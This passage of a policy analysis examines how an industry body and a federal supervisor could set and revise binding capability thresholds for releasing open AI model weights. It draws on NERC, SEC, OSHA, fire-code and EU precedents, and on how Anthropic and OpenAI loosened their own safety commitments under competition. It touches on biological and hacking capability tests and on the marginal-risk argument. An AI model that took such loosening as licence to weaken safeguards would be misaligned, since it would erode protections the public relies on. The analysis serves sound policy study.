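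Thomas doesn't define an inadequate answer, so a supervisor could reject a sound threshold because the White House disliked it. He would require public comment on the request, a reasoned basis for the supervisor's decisions and court review, and he would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects within the body's legal remit. These limits would help against an obviously political decision, but less against a supervisor that moved a cut-off from 50% to 60% and found an expert to defend the change, because judges rarely know enough virology to say which cut-off is right.

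The request should therefore specify what an adequate answer must contain. It could require the body to name the harm and the baseline, give evidence that its tests track the danger, and keep the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold to 5% or less. The supervisor could still reject a weak answer, but it would have to show which requirement the body had missed.

### Which agency should supervise

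To judge a proposed threshold, a supervisor needs biologists or hackers who can tell whether the tests resemble the real harm, people who can draw out a model's full ability, and statisticians who can check the error rates. Some of the evidence may be secret, so staff need security clearances. The supervisor should be able to run the proposed tests itself on a few models. It also needs lawyers to defend the result in court and economists to assess its effect on competition.

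No existing agency has all of this. Thomas says the SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but lacks the technical staff and clearances to assess biological or cyber threats. He thinks the FTC and the FCC carry too much political baggage, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and the Energy Department would see every question as one about energy. A committee of several agencies would be cumbersome, and a new independent agency could take years to set up.

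He would build the supervisor around CAISI. The part of CAISI that tests advanced models would leave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator, but stay in the Commerce Department. CAISI's work on standards, international coordination and foreign models would remain at the institute. This seems the best available choice, because an agency can hire lawyers who know how to review rules more easily than it can hire experts in testing models.

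The same office could end up approving a test, scoring a model on it and hearing the developer's appeal. To reduce this conflict of interest, the people who decide appeals should be separate from those who run the tests, and neither group should report to the other.

The Cato Institute essay proposes putting each of its specialised private bodies under an agency that knows its field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise one on hacking, and the Department of Health and Human Services one on biology. Each decision would draw on more expertise, but a developer could need clearance from several regulators for one model. Section 19 offers a useful compromise by requiring the SEC to consult the Treasury, and answer any written comments, before approving certain rules on trading in government bonds. If the Treasury finds that a rule would burden competition unnecessarily,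 the SEC must find the rule necessary anyway before approving it. A supervisor built around CAISI could have the same duty to consult the health department on biological thresholds, with a short deadline for the reply.

### Presidential control

Until recently, the SEC's independence from the president would have been a strong reason to choose it. *Trump v. Slaughter* removed that reason by overturning a 90-year-old decision that had let Congress protect members of certain agencies from being fired at will, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*. Thomas concludes that Congress should now choose a supervisor for its expertise, since any agency will follow the party in power. He admits that Commerce traditionally favours industry, but expects that to matter less than who is president.

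The ruling also makes the review procedure more important. Under section 215, a president who opposed a threshold could leave it pending, because FERC has no deadline. Under section 19, he would need the agency to disapprove it, and a developer's opponents could challenge the disapproval in court. A duty to approve any threshold that meets the legal test would further limit his discretion.

Those protections are weaker if the law is vague. A president could also press for a strict threshold to hurt an open-weight company he disliked, and a supervisor could describe the threshold as caution. The AI law should therefore require the supervisor to publish its technical staff's recommendation, with secret parts removed, alongside its decision. A president could still overrule the staff, but outsiders would know if he did.

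### Models awaiting release during review

Under the ordinary procedure in both laws, a proposed rule has no force while the agency reviews it. A developer whose model would exceed a new threshold could lawfully publish the weights the day before approval, and it would learn from the notice inviting comments that time was short. Suppose an industry body filed its first biological threshold in January and a member finished an open model above it in February. With every extension in the SEC's timetable, the decision might not come until September, and the member could lawfully release the weights until then.

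An interim hold would prevent this, but only the government should be able to start one. If the industry body could start a hold by filing a proposal, closed-weight developers could stop a competitor for months with a threshold that the supervisor later rejected, which is close to what the Court condemned in *Carter Coal*.

The SEC has 7 business days to reject a filing that doesn't follow the required form, or up to 21 days if the filing is unusually long and complex or raises new issues. An AI supervisor could use a similar period to decide whether a proposed threshold addresses a catastrophic harm and whether publishing weights immediately would defeat its purpose. If both were true, it could order members to withhold the weights of any model above the threshold until it finished its review. Congress would have to authorise such orders and provide a fast appeal.

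The hold might last 120 days, with one extension of 60 days if the supervisor published its reasons. The developer could still sell hosted access during that time. If the supervisor still hadn't decided by the end, the hold should probably lapse, even though this could permanently release a dangerous model. Continuing the hold would let a president ban an open model indefinitely by doing nothing. Nobody in government would yet have accepted the threshold as law, and a supervisor that believed the model was dangerous would have had six months to approve a rule that would stop it.

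When the supervisor finds a proposal flawed but useful, it should approve it and order improvements by a fixed date, as FERC did with the cold-weather standards. If it returned the whole threshold for redrafting, the interim hold would end and a member could publish a model that even the flawed threshold would have blocked.

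## Faster procedures and what each gives up

An AI body that drafted a threshold at NERC's usual pace and then waited 90 days for its supervisor would almost certainly finish after open models had caught up. Existing bodies have faster procedures. Most of these procedures remove somebody's chance to object before a rule takes effect, and the others save time by postponing the most disputed requirement.

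### Rules that take effect on filing

Some FINRA rules take effect on the day FINRA files them with the SEC. Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act allows this for fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative matters. The SEC has added a category for changes that don't significantly affect investors or competition. For those, FINRA normally gives the SEC five business days' notice and waits 30 days after filing before it applies the change. The SEC can suspend any of these rules within 60 days of filing. If it does, it must then decide whether to approve the rule. The public can comment, but often only after the rule has taken effect.

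Thomas would let an AI body update its tests this way. The route is fast enough, but rules take effect without prior approval, and a suspension under section 19 doesn't undo what happened while the rule was in force. If the SEC suspends a fee after six weeks, some brokerage firms have overpaid for six weeks. If an AI body replaced a test with an easier one, a developer could publish weights the next day, and a suspension six weeks later couldn't undo the release.

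If a stricter test took effect on filing, a developer would have to withhold a model because of a private body's decision that no official had yet accepted. The private nondelegation doctrine may not allow this. For decades, exchanges have used this route for changes such as fees, but a fee change is a much smaller burden than a ban on releasing a product.

Section 19 also has an emergency procedure that avoids this problem. The SEC can put a proposed rule into effect at once if that is necessary to protect investors or keep markets orderly, and the SRO must then promptly file the rule in the ordinary way. The public can still comment afterwards, but a government agency makes the first decision.

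### NERC's board powers and the inverter standard

Section 321 of NERC's rules lets its board act when voters reject a standard that a regulator has ordered. The board can send the draft back, require a public technical conference and order another ballot within 45 days. If the draft then gets at least 60% but less than the usual two-thirds, the board can adopt it after hearing from the public. If support is lower, the board can have a standard written and adopt it after a public comment period, as it did for a cold weather standard.

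Section 322, added in 2023, lets the board order work on a standard without waiting for a regulator. NERC's task force described both powers as a backstop for the "unlikely event" that the usual process fails, but it failed twice in the following year.

The first case concerned solar, wind and battery plants, which connect to the grid through inverters, devices that convert direct current to alternating current. When a fault briefly disturbs the voltage, the inverters' software may disconnect a plant to protect it. If many plants disconnect at once, a small fault can cause a large loss of power. "Ride-through" means staying connected during the disturbance.

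FERC ordered new inverter standards on 19 October 2023, with the first group, including ride-through, due by 4 November 2024. Voters kept rejecting the ride-through drafts, so on 15 August 2024 NERC's board used section 321 for the first time. NERC held a technical conference in early September, the drafters revised the text, and it passed with more than two-thirds of the vote. The board adopted it on 8 October, 54 days after invoking section 321, and NERC filed it on the last permitted day.

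The voters approved the standard, so the board never had to overrule them. Before August, another rejection meant another draft, but afterwards the board could respond to one by adopting a standard by itself. The conference may also have helped, because plant owners, equipment makers and drafters met there to argue about what existing machines could do. The standard lets owners of existing plants claim exemptions if their hardware can't comply.

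FERC took another 262 days to approve it, much longer than the reviews described earlier, because it ran a formal rulemaking with its own public comments. Approval came on 24 July 2025. A year later, NERC's voters were already approving a revised version, with 88.12% in the July ballot recorded in NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary* (2026), a list kept by New York's reliability council. The revision passed its final ballot on 7 August. Three days after that, a guide to "enforcement discretion" for the original standard appeared, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body for Texas. (Enforcement discretion means that the enforcer may choose not to penalise certain violations.)

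FERC often asks for changes to standards that went through every ordinary step, so the need for a revision can't be blamed entirely on those 54 days. But the board's power sped up only the last two months of drafting, in a process that took 21 months from FERC's order to its approval.

Section 321 would add little to an AI body whose independent governors already adopt thresholds by majority vote, because the developers would have no veto to override. The technical conference is worth copying, though, because a two-day meeting at which an open-weight developer can question the people who designed a virology test might settle more questions than a month of written comments. An AI body would also need something like section 322, so its board could start work without waiting for a member to file a request or for the supervisor to notice a danger.

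### Eight months to a data-centre standard

NERC's fastest recent large project covers "computational loads", meaning data centres and cryptocurrency mines. These sites can cause the opposite problem from the one inverters cause. When the voltage dips, data centres may switch to backup power, and if many do so at once, the grid suddenly has more generation than it needs.

NERC had been studying the problem since an incident in July 2024. It formed a task force that October, published a paper on the risks in July 2025 and sent the industry a first alert in September 2025 (Lauby 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). When the formal project began in March 2026, NERC had already done about 20 months of groundwork that its drafters didn't have to repeat.

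| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 March | The Standards Committee accepts the request and appoints a drafting team |
| 1–30 April | Public comment on the request |
| May | The committee authorises drafting |
| 16 July | FERC orders NERC to file by 31 December |
| 19 August – 18 September | Public comment on the first drafts, with a ballot from 9 September |
| By 15 October | The standards pass their final ballot |
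| November | NERC files them with FERC |

The first date comes from FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) and a timeline in Wharton's *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (2026). The April edition of NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) gives 16 March instead. On 15 October, POWER's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026) reported the final vote. That report appeared 27 days after the first ballot closed, too soon for another ordinary 30-day round, so the drafts probably passed at the first attempt, which is rare.

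FERC's order contributed less to the speed than its date suggests, because NERC had told FERC in March that it intended to file by the end of the year and was already drafting when the order came. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", and its deadline probably made voters less willing to risk a rejection, especially after they had seen the board use section 321 twice. The order also told NERC to submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

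Scoping took about two months, compared with an average of nine for projects begun in 2019. The committee saved time by appointing the drafting team at the meeting where it accepted the request, instead of waiting for nominations. NERC also recruited outside specialists to a short-term advisory group, and each promised at least three hours a week. In July, the updated *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) still allowed 45 days of comment on the first draft and a second comment period in the last quarter. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) shows that the first period was cut to 30 days. The second apparently became unnecessary.

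The drafters probably saved the most time through their choice of content. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, says they concentrated on procedures, reused the language of existing standards and left out technical details that were still changing or might differ between regions. One of the three new standards covers how a data centre connects to the grid and what information its owner provides for computer models. Another requires owners to supply operating data and follow the grid operator's instructions, and the third requires equipment that records disturbances. Each draws on rules that power companies already knew, so voters had less unfamiliar wording to worry about.

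None of the three standards specifies how large a disturbance a data centre must ride through, though FERC and NERC's board had both marked that as a high priority. On 22 July, six days after FERC's order, data centres in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts after a fault that the grid's protection had cleared as expected. The new standards would have produced better recordings but wouldn't have required the data centres to stay connected. In August, the request for a ride-through standard was still going through NERC's technical committees, and Meier expected the work to continue into 2027.

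An AI body could copy this approach for the procedural parts of a weights rule. It could require developers to test a model, keep the results and notify the body 30 days before publishing weights, which would largely reuse what they already do under their own frameworks. This requirement would be worth having early, because developers may otherwise give very little notice. But the cut-off score is the AI equivalent of the ride-through requirement. If the body left it for a second phase, developers could publish dangerous models in the meantime as long as they tested them, kept the results and gave notice.

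NERC did have to choose one disputed number, the size at which a data centre comes under the standards. The April draft set it at 20 megawatts, for sites connected at 60 kilovolts or more, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). After the first comments, NERC raised the figures to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts, so a 40-megawatt site was no longer covered, and opened the revision for another 30 days of comment (NERC, 2026). NERC put these criteria in its Rules of Procedure and revised them through public comment, separately from the ballot on the standards. That let the drafters keep working while others argued about the number, but voters approved duties without voting directly on who would bear them.

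NERC also used a quicker but weaker tool. In early May it issued a Level 3 alert, a list of "essential actions" for power companies, less than a month after sharing a draft. NERC intended the alert to cover the period while it wrote the standards (NERC 2026). Companies have to report what they did in response, but NERC can't penalise them for declining to act. An AI body could send a similar alert within days of a worrying test result, asking members to withhold the weights of comparable models. Most might comply, at least for a few weeks, but a single refusal could defeat the alert, as with any voluntary measure on open weights.

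POWER's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) confirmed that NERC submitted the data-centre standards in November, more than a month before the deadline. FERC had not approved them by early December. Eight months from launch to filing is very fast for NERC, but open models have been catching up at hacking in less time.

### NERC's planned procedure

NERC wants to write standards faster even when there is no emergency. In February 2026 its board accepted the final recommendations of a task force on the standards process. The recommendations call for setting priorities twice a year, drawing drafters from standing pools of experts, simplifying the ballots and creating expedited tracks for urgent projects (Mitchell 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

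After the board accepted the recommendations, NERC's staff still had to turn them into rules. They invited informal comments on a first version from 18 May to 17 June. The formal text went out on 26 August for 60 days of comment, with a ballot from 16 to 26 October, according to Coyne (2026) in *Standards Update*. The voters in that ballot were the existing ones, whom the plan would replace with a pool of about 24. The changes need FERC's approval, and NERC expects to start using them in the second half of 2027. On that schedule, the effort to speed up standards will have taken more than two years from the creation of the task force in February 2025.

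The expert pools look like the most useful part for an AI body. A standing pool would avoid most of the wait for public nominations when a drafter leaves, but whoever chooses the pool gains influence over every later standard. If an AI body filled its pool mainly from the laboratories that sell hosted models, open-weight developers could find the same people drafting each threshold. Publishing the experts' names and employers, and letting universities and open-weight users nominate some of them, would reduce that risk with little delay.

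Setting priorities twice a year is harder to recommend. It suits a body with dozens of projects and too few volunteers, because it stops weaker ideas from taking up drafters' time. But if a danger appeared in February, just after the January round, work on it might have to wait until July, and that wait alone could be longer than the lag before an open model caught up. The expedited track would therefore have to be easy to enter, but if it were too easy, every sponsor would call a project urgent and the priorities would have little effect.

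Changing the system also causes delays. NERC plans to abolish the Standards Committee, which currently decides whether to accept a request. Meier warned in August that this made it uncertain when the next requests on data centres could begin. A new AI body can avoid these delays by adopting a fast procedure before any project depends on a slow one.

### Temporary standards

The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code was at issue in the conduit case, revises its codes every few years but can change them in between through tentative interim amendments, which anyone can propose. A proposed amendment goes out for public comment, and the responsible committee votes separately on whether it is technically sound and whether there is an emergency. Both votes normally need three-quarters support. A council then decides whether to issue the amendment.

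The amendment lasts only until the next edition of the code. It automatically becomes a proposal for that edition and must go through the full process like any other. If the committee doesn't confirm it, it lapses. The association gives up early scrutiny through the long cycle of drafts and meetings, but that scrutiny still happens later. The separate vote on urgency is a good safeguard, because people who like a proposal can easily persuade themselves that it can't wait.

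US workplace safety law has a stricter emergency procedure. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency standard without taking comments first if workers face "grave danger". The standard takes effect on publication, and OSHA then has six months to replace it with a permanent one. The Fifth Circuit counted ten such standards in OSHA's first fifty years. Opponents challenged six in court, and only one of those six survived.

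That record is a warning for anyone planning an emergency AI threshold, because judges know that an agency can use an emergency to avoid hearing objections. The developer of a harmless model would also have a sympathetic case. The body would need to document what the tests found, why the ordinary procedure would finish too late, and why a milder measure, such as an alert, wouldn't work.

An expiry date helps answer the charge that closed-weight companies are using a temporary rule to keep a rival off the market. But if a weights threshold expires for even a single day, a developer can lawfully publish a dangerous model, and restoring the threshold will not recall the weights. A lapse in an interim fire rule is easier to correct, because the association can restore the rule and buildings can comply again. For weights, the permanent rule, or at least a hold ordered by the supervisor, therefore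 has to start before the temporary one ends.

### The EU's code of practice

While Europe's formal standards bodies were missing their deadlines, the European Commission had a separate code of practice written for general-purpose AI, the category that includes large language models. The AI Act called for the code by 2 May 2025. Developers could use it to show they were meeting the Act's duties until formal standards existed.

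The Commission opened the process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. It divided them into four working groups and appointed independent experts to lead them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each and decided what to change without a vote of the participants. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but only a little over nine months after the opening session. The duties it explained began to apply on 2 August.

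Leaving out the vote saved the time that NERC spends on failed ballots and prevented any group of companies from blocking the text. But participants had no formal way to stop experts who ignored a good objection. Model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which some civil society groups thought gave the developers too much influence. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives then had to judge the code adequate, so the final decision remained with public authorities.

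Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta, which published open weights, refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, but it can argue for its own way of complying. This would be a serious gap for a weights threshold, because the developers whose models it would affect have the most reason not to sign.

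The safety chapter also leaves out the number that is hardest to agree on, a common cut-off score, much as NERC did. It names the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, including help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Each developer then defines its own tiers of capability and explains what level of risk it accepts. Independent experts agreed on this approach within nine months. It is much less clear that they could have agreed on a common score, and the code provides no evidence either way.

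### The routes compared

| Route | Time taken | What it gives up | Best use for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on filing | Same day, or about a month for some changes | Government approval in advance | Test updates that don't change which models are held |
| Board power (inverters) | 54 days to adoption, after earlier drafts had failed | The voters' power to keep rejecting drafts | A technical conference when drafters are stuck |
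| Narrow first phase (data centres) | 8 months from launch to filing | The most disputed requirement, until later | Duties to test and give notice |
| NERC's planned procedure | Not yet in use | Direct votes for most companies | A standing pool of drafters |
| Temporary standard | Immediate at OSHA; fire codes allow time for comments and votes | Full scrutiny before the rule starts | An emergency threshold |
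| EU code | Just over 9 months | A vote, and a duty to sign | A common description of harms and test methods |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the inverter figure covers only the last stage of a much longer project and the data-centre figure leaves out FERC's review. Even so, only the first and fifth routes could reliably put a threshold in force within 4 months of a surprise. Both let a rule bind people before everyone affected has had a proper hearing, so an AI body should limit how much each can do.

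### One design on a calendar

Suppose Congress has created the body and its supervisor, and the body starts work on its first biological rule on 11 January 2027. It puts the rule and the first version of the technical annex through the full procedure together. The rule covers the harm, the assumed attacker, the baseline and the duty to withhold weights.

On 1 April, evaluators can't rule out that a new closed model has crossed the level the drafters are discussing. If open models follow 4 to 7 months later, as they have in hacking ability, the first open model at that level could arrive between 1 August and 1 November. The full rule won't be ready by then, so the body also starts an emergency threshold.

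| Date | Full rule and annex | Emergency threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The request opens for 30 days of comment | |
| 1 April | Drafting continues | Evaluators report the result, and the body sends members an alert |
| 15 April | | The draft opens for 14 days of comment |
| 6 May | | Independent governors vote |
| 10 May | The first draft opens for 45 days of comment | |
| 27 May | | A Senate-confirmed official signs, and the threshold takes effect |
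| 9 August | The second draft opens for 30 days of comment | |
| 1 October | The body files the rule, and the supervisor orders a 120-day hold | |
| 23 November | | The threshold expires after 180 days |
| 30 December | The supervisor approves the rule after 90 days | |

The full rule would take 353 days, which is optimistic because it allows only three months for writing the first draft and assumes that the second one passes. Even so, the rule would take effect two to five months after the first open model's release. The emergency threshold takes 56 days from the evaluators' report and would be in force about two months before the earliest date for that release. If the lag were only 64 days, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the threshold would take effect eight days before the release, and a delay of more than eight days at any step would let the weights out.

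The emergency route's two weeks are hardly enough for a university to read the proposal, let alone run its own tests. Because its own annex wouldn't be finished, the body would also have to borrow existing tests, and it would know less about how well those tests track the danger. It should therefore follow the fire association and require three-quarters of the independent governors to agree both that the threshold is sound and that it can't wait. With 12 independent governors, that means nine votes on each question.

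The official's signature gives a private body's rule the government approval it needs to be binding. An official who refused to sign would have to publish reasons.

The supervisor's hold on 1 October, described earlier for models awaiting release during review, covers the gap between the end of the emergency threshold and the approval of the full rule. Without it, a developer could lawfully publish the weights for 37 days. If the body hadn't filed a full rule by 23 November, the emergency threshold would lapse. The law should also forbid the body to issue another emergency threshold for the same harm on the same evidence, because a series of temporary rules could become a permanent ban without a full hearing. Even so, a developer whose model was harmless but couldn't be cleared might have to withhold the weights for seven months, from 27 May to 30 December, under rules that hadn't finished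 the full procedure.

After December, the body could use quick filing to keep the annex up to date. It would need a way to tell a minor update from a change in the threshold, which Thomas's April plan doesn't provide. One way is to keep a set of, say, ten reference models, some clearly harmless and some close to the threshold, and run the old and new tests on all of them with the same effort. If every model gets the same verdict from both, the update could take effect on filing, though the supervisor could suspend it for 60 days. Ten models can't reveal every difference between the tests, so the body should add new ones as capabilities change.

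An update that changes a verdict is not minor, and its timing should depend on the direction of the change. Suppose the body files a replacement test on 1 March 2028. If the new test would hold a model that the old one cleared, it should take effect only when the official signs it, with a target of ten business days (15 March). If it would clear a model that the old one held, it should take effect after the full 60 days, on 30 April, and only if the official has approved it by then. Until that date, the old test would apply.

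## When a threshold should be tightened or relaxed

An AI industry body that can change a threshold within weeks still has to decide what justifies a change. Four developments seem sufficient: new evidence of harm, better methods of eliciting a model's capabilities, stronger defences, and the publication of an equally capable model elsewhere. The last is the most contested, because a developer that wants to publish its model can often point to a rival that already has.

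### Harm, elicitation and defences

New evidence of harm can come from an incident or a test. In August 2026 OpenAI had both an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company acting alone can tighten its rules that quickly, and an industry body could come close if its rules let it act on serious but incomplete evidence.

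Evidence about harm can also support relaxing a threshold. If, in a large laboratory trial, volunteers using a model well above the threshold did no better than volunteers without it, the threshold would probably be too low.

Better elicitation usually justifies more caution. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because prompting methods and tools keep improving. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. When testers find a better technique that attackers could also use, the body can keep the same cut-off score, but it has to retest every cleared model whose weights are still private.

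Stronger defences are a good reason to relax some rules, but a developer's own safeguards shouldn't count as a reason to publish weights. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) cites much stronger protections against harmful hacking. Those protections depend largely on OpenAI running the model. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that it might be "difficult or impossible" for its safeguards to pass its tests if it released the weights. For open weights, the defences that matter are outside the model, such as software patches, vaccines and screening of DNA orders.

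The illustrative biological threshold would not account for such defences. In the five-step attack described earlier, a model doubled the team's overall chance of success from about 1% to 2%. If better screening halved the chance of success at one step, whether or not the team used the model, those figures would fall to about 0.5% and 1%. The model would still double the team's chance and stay above the threshold, although it would add half a percentage point instead of one. A body that wants to take defences into account therefore has to consider the added chance as well as the ratio.

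### The marginal-risk argument

Withholding a model's weights achieves little if attackers can already download an equally useful model. This is the marginal-risk argument, and in its simplest form it is correct. The risk that a release adds is

added risk = R(public models and the new one) − R(public models alone)

where R is the chance of a successful attack, given the models that anyone can download. If the new model offers attackers nothing extra, the difference is zero, and withholding it only deprives researchers and companies of something useful. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief, finds that six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) consider their competitors' models in this way. In practice, a company might weaken its own safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones.

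The argument depends on the two models being equivalent, and a body can easily misjudge this. Models with the same score on a biology test may differ once an attacker trains them further. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips is less available than an equally capable one that runs on a workstation. A rival's hosted service is not equivalent to published weights.

Measurement error makes a false match more likely. Suppose the body tests each model on 200 separate tasks and calls two models equal unless the new one scores significantly higher. For scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so only a lead of more than 8.2 points would count as significant. The body would still call a model equal about three times in four if it were really five points better. If each developer could compare its model with the most recently exempted one, four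 releases, each five points better than the last, would raise the level of publicly available models by 20 points, perhaps without the body ever finding a significant difference.

The body can prevent this by making the developer prove that its model is not meaningfully stronger. If "meaningfully" meant five points, a developer testing on 200 tasks could show this with 95% confidence only if its model scored at least 3.2 points below the public one. With 3,200 tasks, its model could score up to 2.9 points above the public one and still pass. The comparison should always be with the outside model that justified the first exemption. Otherwise, members could compare their models with one another's exempted models, and the small gains allowed each time would add up.

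A new model that is only as strong overall as a public one can still add risk if it is good at different things. Suppose the public model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% at two of the five steps, and the new model does the same at two others. Either model alone raises the team's overall chance from 1% to about 2.3%, but both together raise it to about 5.2%. The new model would pass a test of overall equivalence, yet releasing it would more than double the team's chance of success. Testers should therefore compare models step by step and test the new model together with those already public.

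### How developers changed their own commitments

Anthropic's revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy are the best-documented case of a developer relaxing its commitments because of competition. Before February 2026, Anthropic called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If it could not protect a model adequately, it would withdraw the model or pause training, depending on which protection was missing.

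The version of 24 February dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main reason was that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

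Anthropic gave three more reasons in its announcement. First, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results were too ambiguous to persuade others that the models were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, government action had been slow. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help, including security against the most capable state hackers.

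Under the new policy, Anthropic must still delay a highly capable model in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Semafor quotes a board member who preferred this flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But an industry body exists largely to bind its members, since each will be most tempted to publish weights when a rival is about to.

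The old commitment was also weaker than it looked, because it had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They point out that such a clause gives a company a reason to argue that its own added risk is small, even when it isn't. They worry that other companies will use the February change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but they prefer honest limits to promises that a company wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

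OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. When it announced the framework, OpenAI summarised the clause as "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

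OpenAI's conditions are a better model for an industry body than Anthropic's reasoning because they require a confirmed release rather than a forecast of one. The last condition would also rule out most open releases, because a developer that publishes weights can hardly be more protective than a rival that has published comparable weights. On a strict reading, that condition could justify loosening a hosted model's filters but not copying the rival's release. The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

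The timing of a revision can matter as much as its content. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the risk. That may well be right, but when a rule changes just as it starts to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer is correcting a mistake or making the rule easier to meet.

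It can also be hard to tell from the wording whether a revision is stricter. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July it covered events comparable to COVID-19, which is stricter, but it also described the necessary expertise more exactly, which could exclude some models. Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the threat better. An industry body should assess its reference models under both wordings and publish which verdicts change.

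### Pressure from outside the body

Thomas argues that a common binding rule would remove the pressure behind Anthropic's change, because no company would fall behind by meeting a standard that applied to all of them. Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar point about security, writing that one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them. Thomas is probably right about the body's members. A member could no longer justify a release by what another member might do, since the rule would stop both.

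Developers outside the body would still release model weights. An American open-weight company might have to withhold a model while Moonshot or Z.ai gave away a comparable one, and it could cite each such release as another reason to relax the threshold. Closed-weight members would feel less pressure because they could keep selling hosted access, although a free rival might force down their prices.

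The registry of open-weight models that Thomas proposes would weaken the commercial part of the argument for relaxing a threshold, because a foreign model above the threshold could not easily take a member's business customers in the United States. The model could still win customers abroad, but a member that isn't losing customers at home has less reason to demand a looser threshold.

In the long run, Thomas favours Google's idea of reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises the others' approvals. This would help with open weights only if China enforced a similar threshold on its own developers.

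Without such an agreement, a threshold can still give defenders more time. Open models have been months behind closed ones at hacking, and defenders can use those months to fix flaws. Once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, most of that benefit is gone and an exemption may be sensible. The body should not grant one earlier just because a foreign release looks inevitable, since that would take away time the threshold was meant to give defenders.

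### Quick to tighten, slow to relax

Because nobody can undo a release, the body should need less evidence to tighten a threshold than to relax it. How much less depends on how much harm waiting does. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, publishing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, and each month of withholding does society 3 units of harm. A three-month trial that detects 80% of dangerous models, and never flags a harmless one, would be worth running, because the delay would do 9 units of harm and the trial would prevent an expected 16 (2% × 1,000 × 80%).

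If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.4%. A second trial of the same quality would again lose 9 units but prevent an expected loss of only about 3, so the body should let the developer publish. If the harm were 10,000 units, the second trial would be worthwhile too. These numbers are invented, but they show that irreversibility justifies waiting only while the wait is likely to produce useful evidence.

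Delaying the release of weights hurts several groups. Researchers can't study a hosted model as closely, or reliably repeat an experiment after the developer changes it. Small companies have fewer alternatives to the large laboratories' products. Defenders lose tools. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra's hacking abilities would block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. A hospital that isn't allowed to send its data to an outside company would lose even more from a ban on open weights, because it couldn't use the hosted version either. Members could lend weights under contract, but a small hospital might struggle to meet the security terms.

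A threshold that is too strict can also make members less honest. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have led to very costly safeguards or a pause. Outside testing reduces this problem, but developers would still have a reason to hide early results.

ARI proposes the strongest asymmetry. Its regulator could relax technical requirements as safety methods improved, but could never reduce the public's existing margin of safety. Separating requirements from margins is useful. For example, suppose the rule sets the margin at a doubling of an attacker's chance of success. If a large trial shows that models at the cut-off raise that chance by only 50%, the body can raise the cut-off without reducing the margin.

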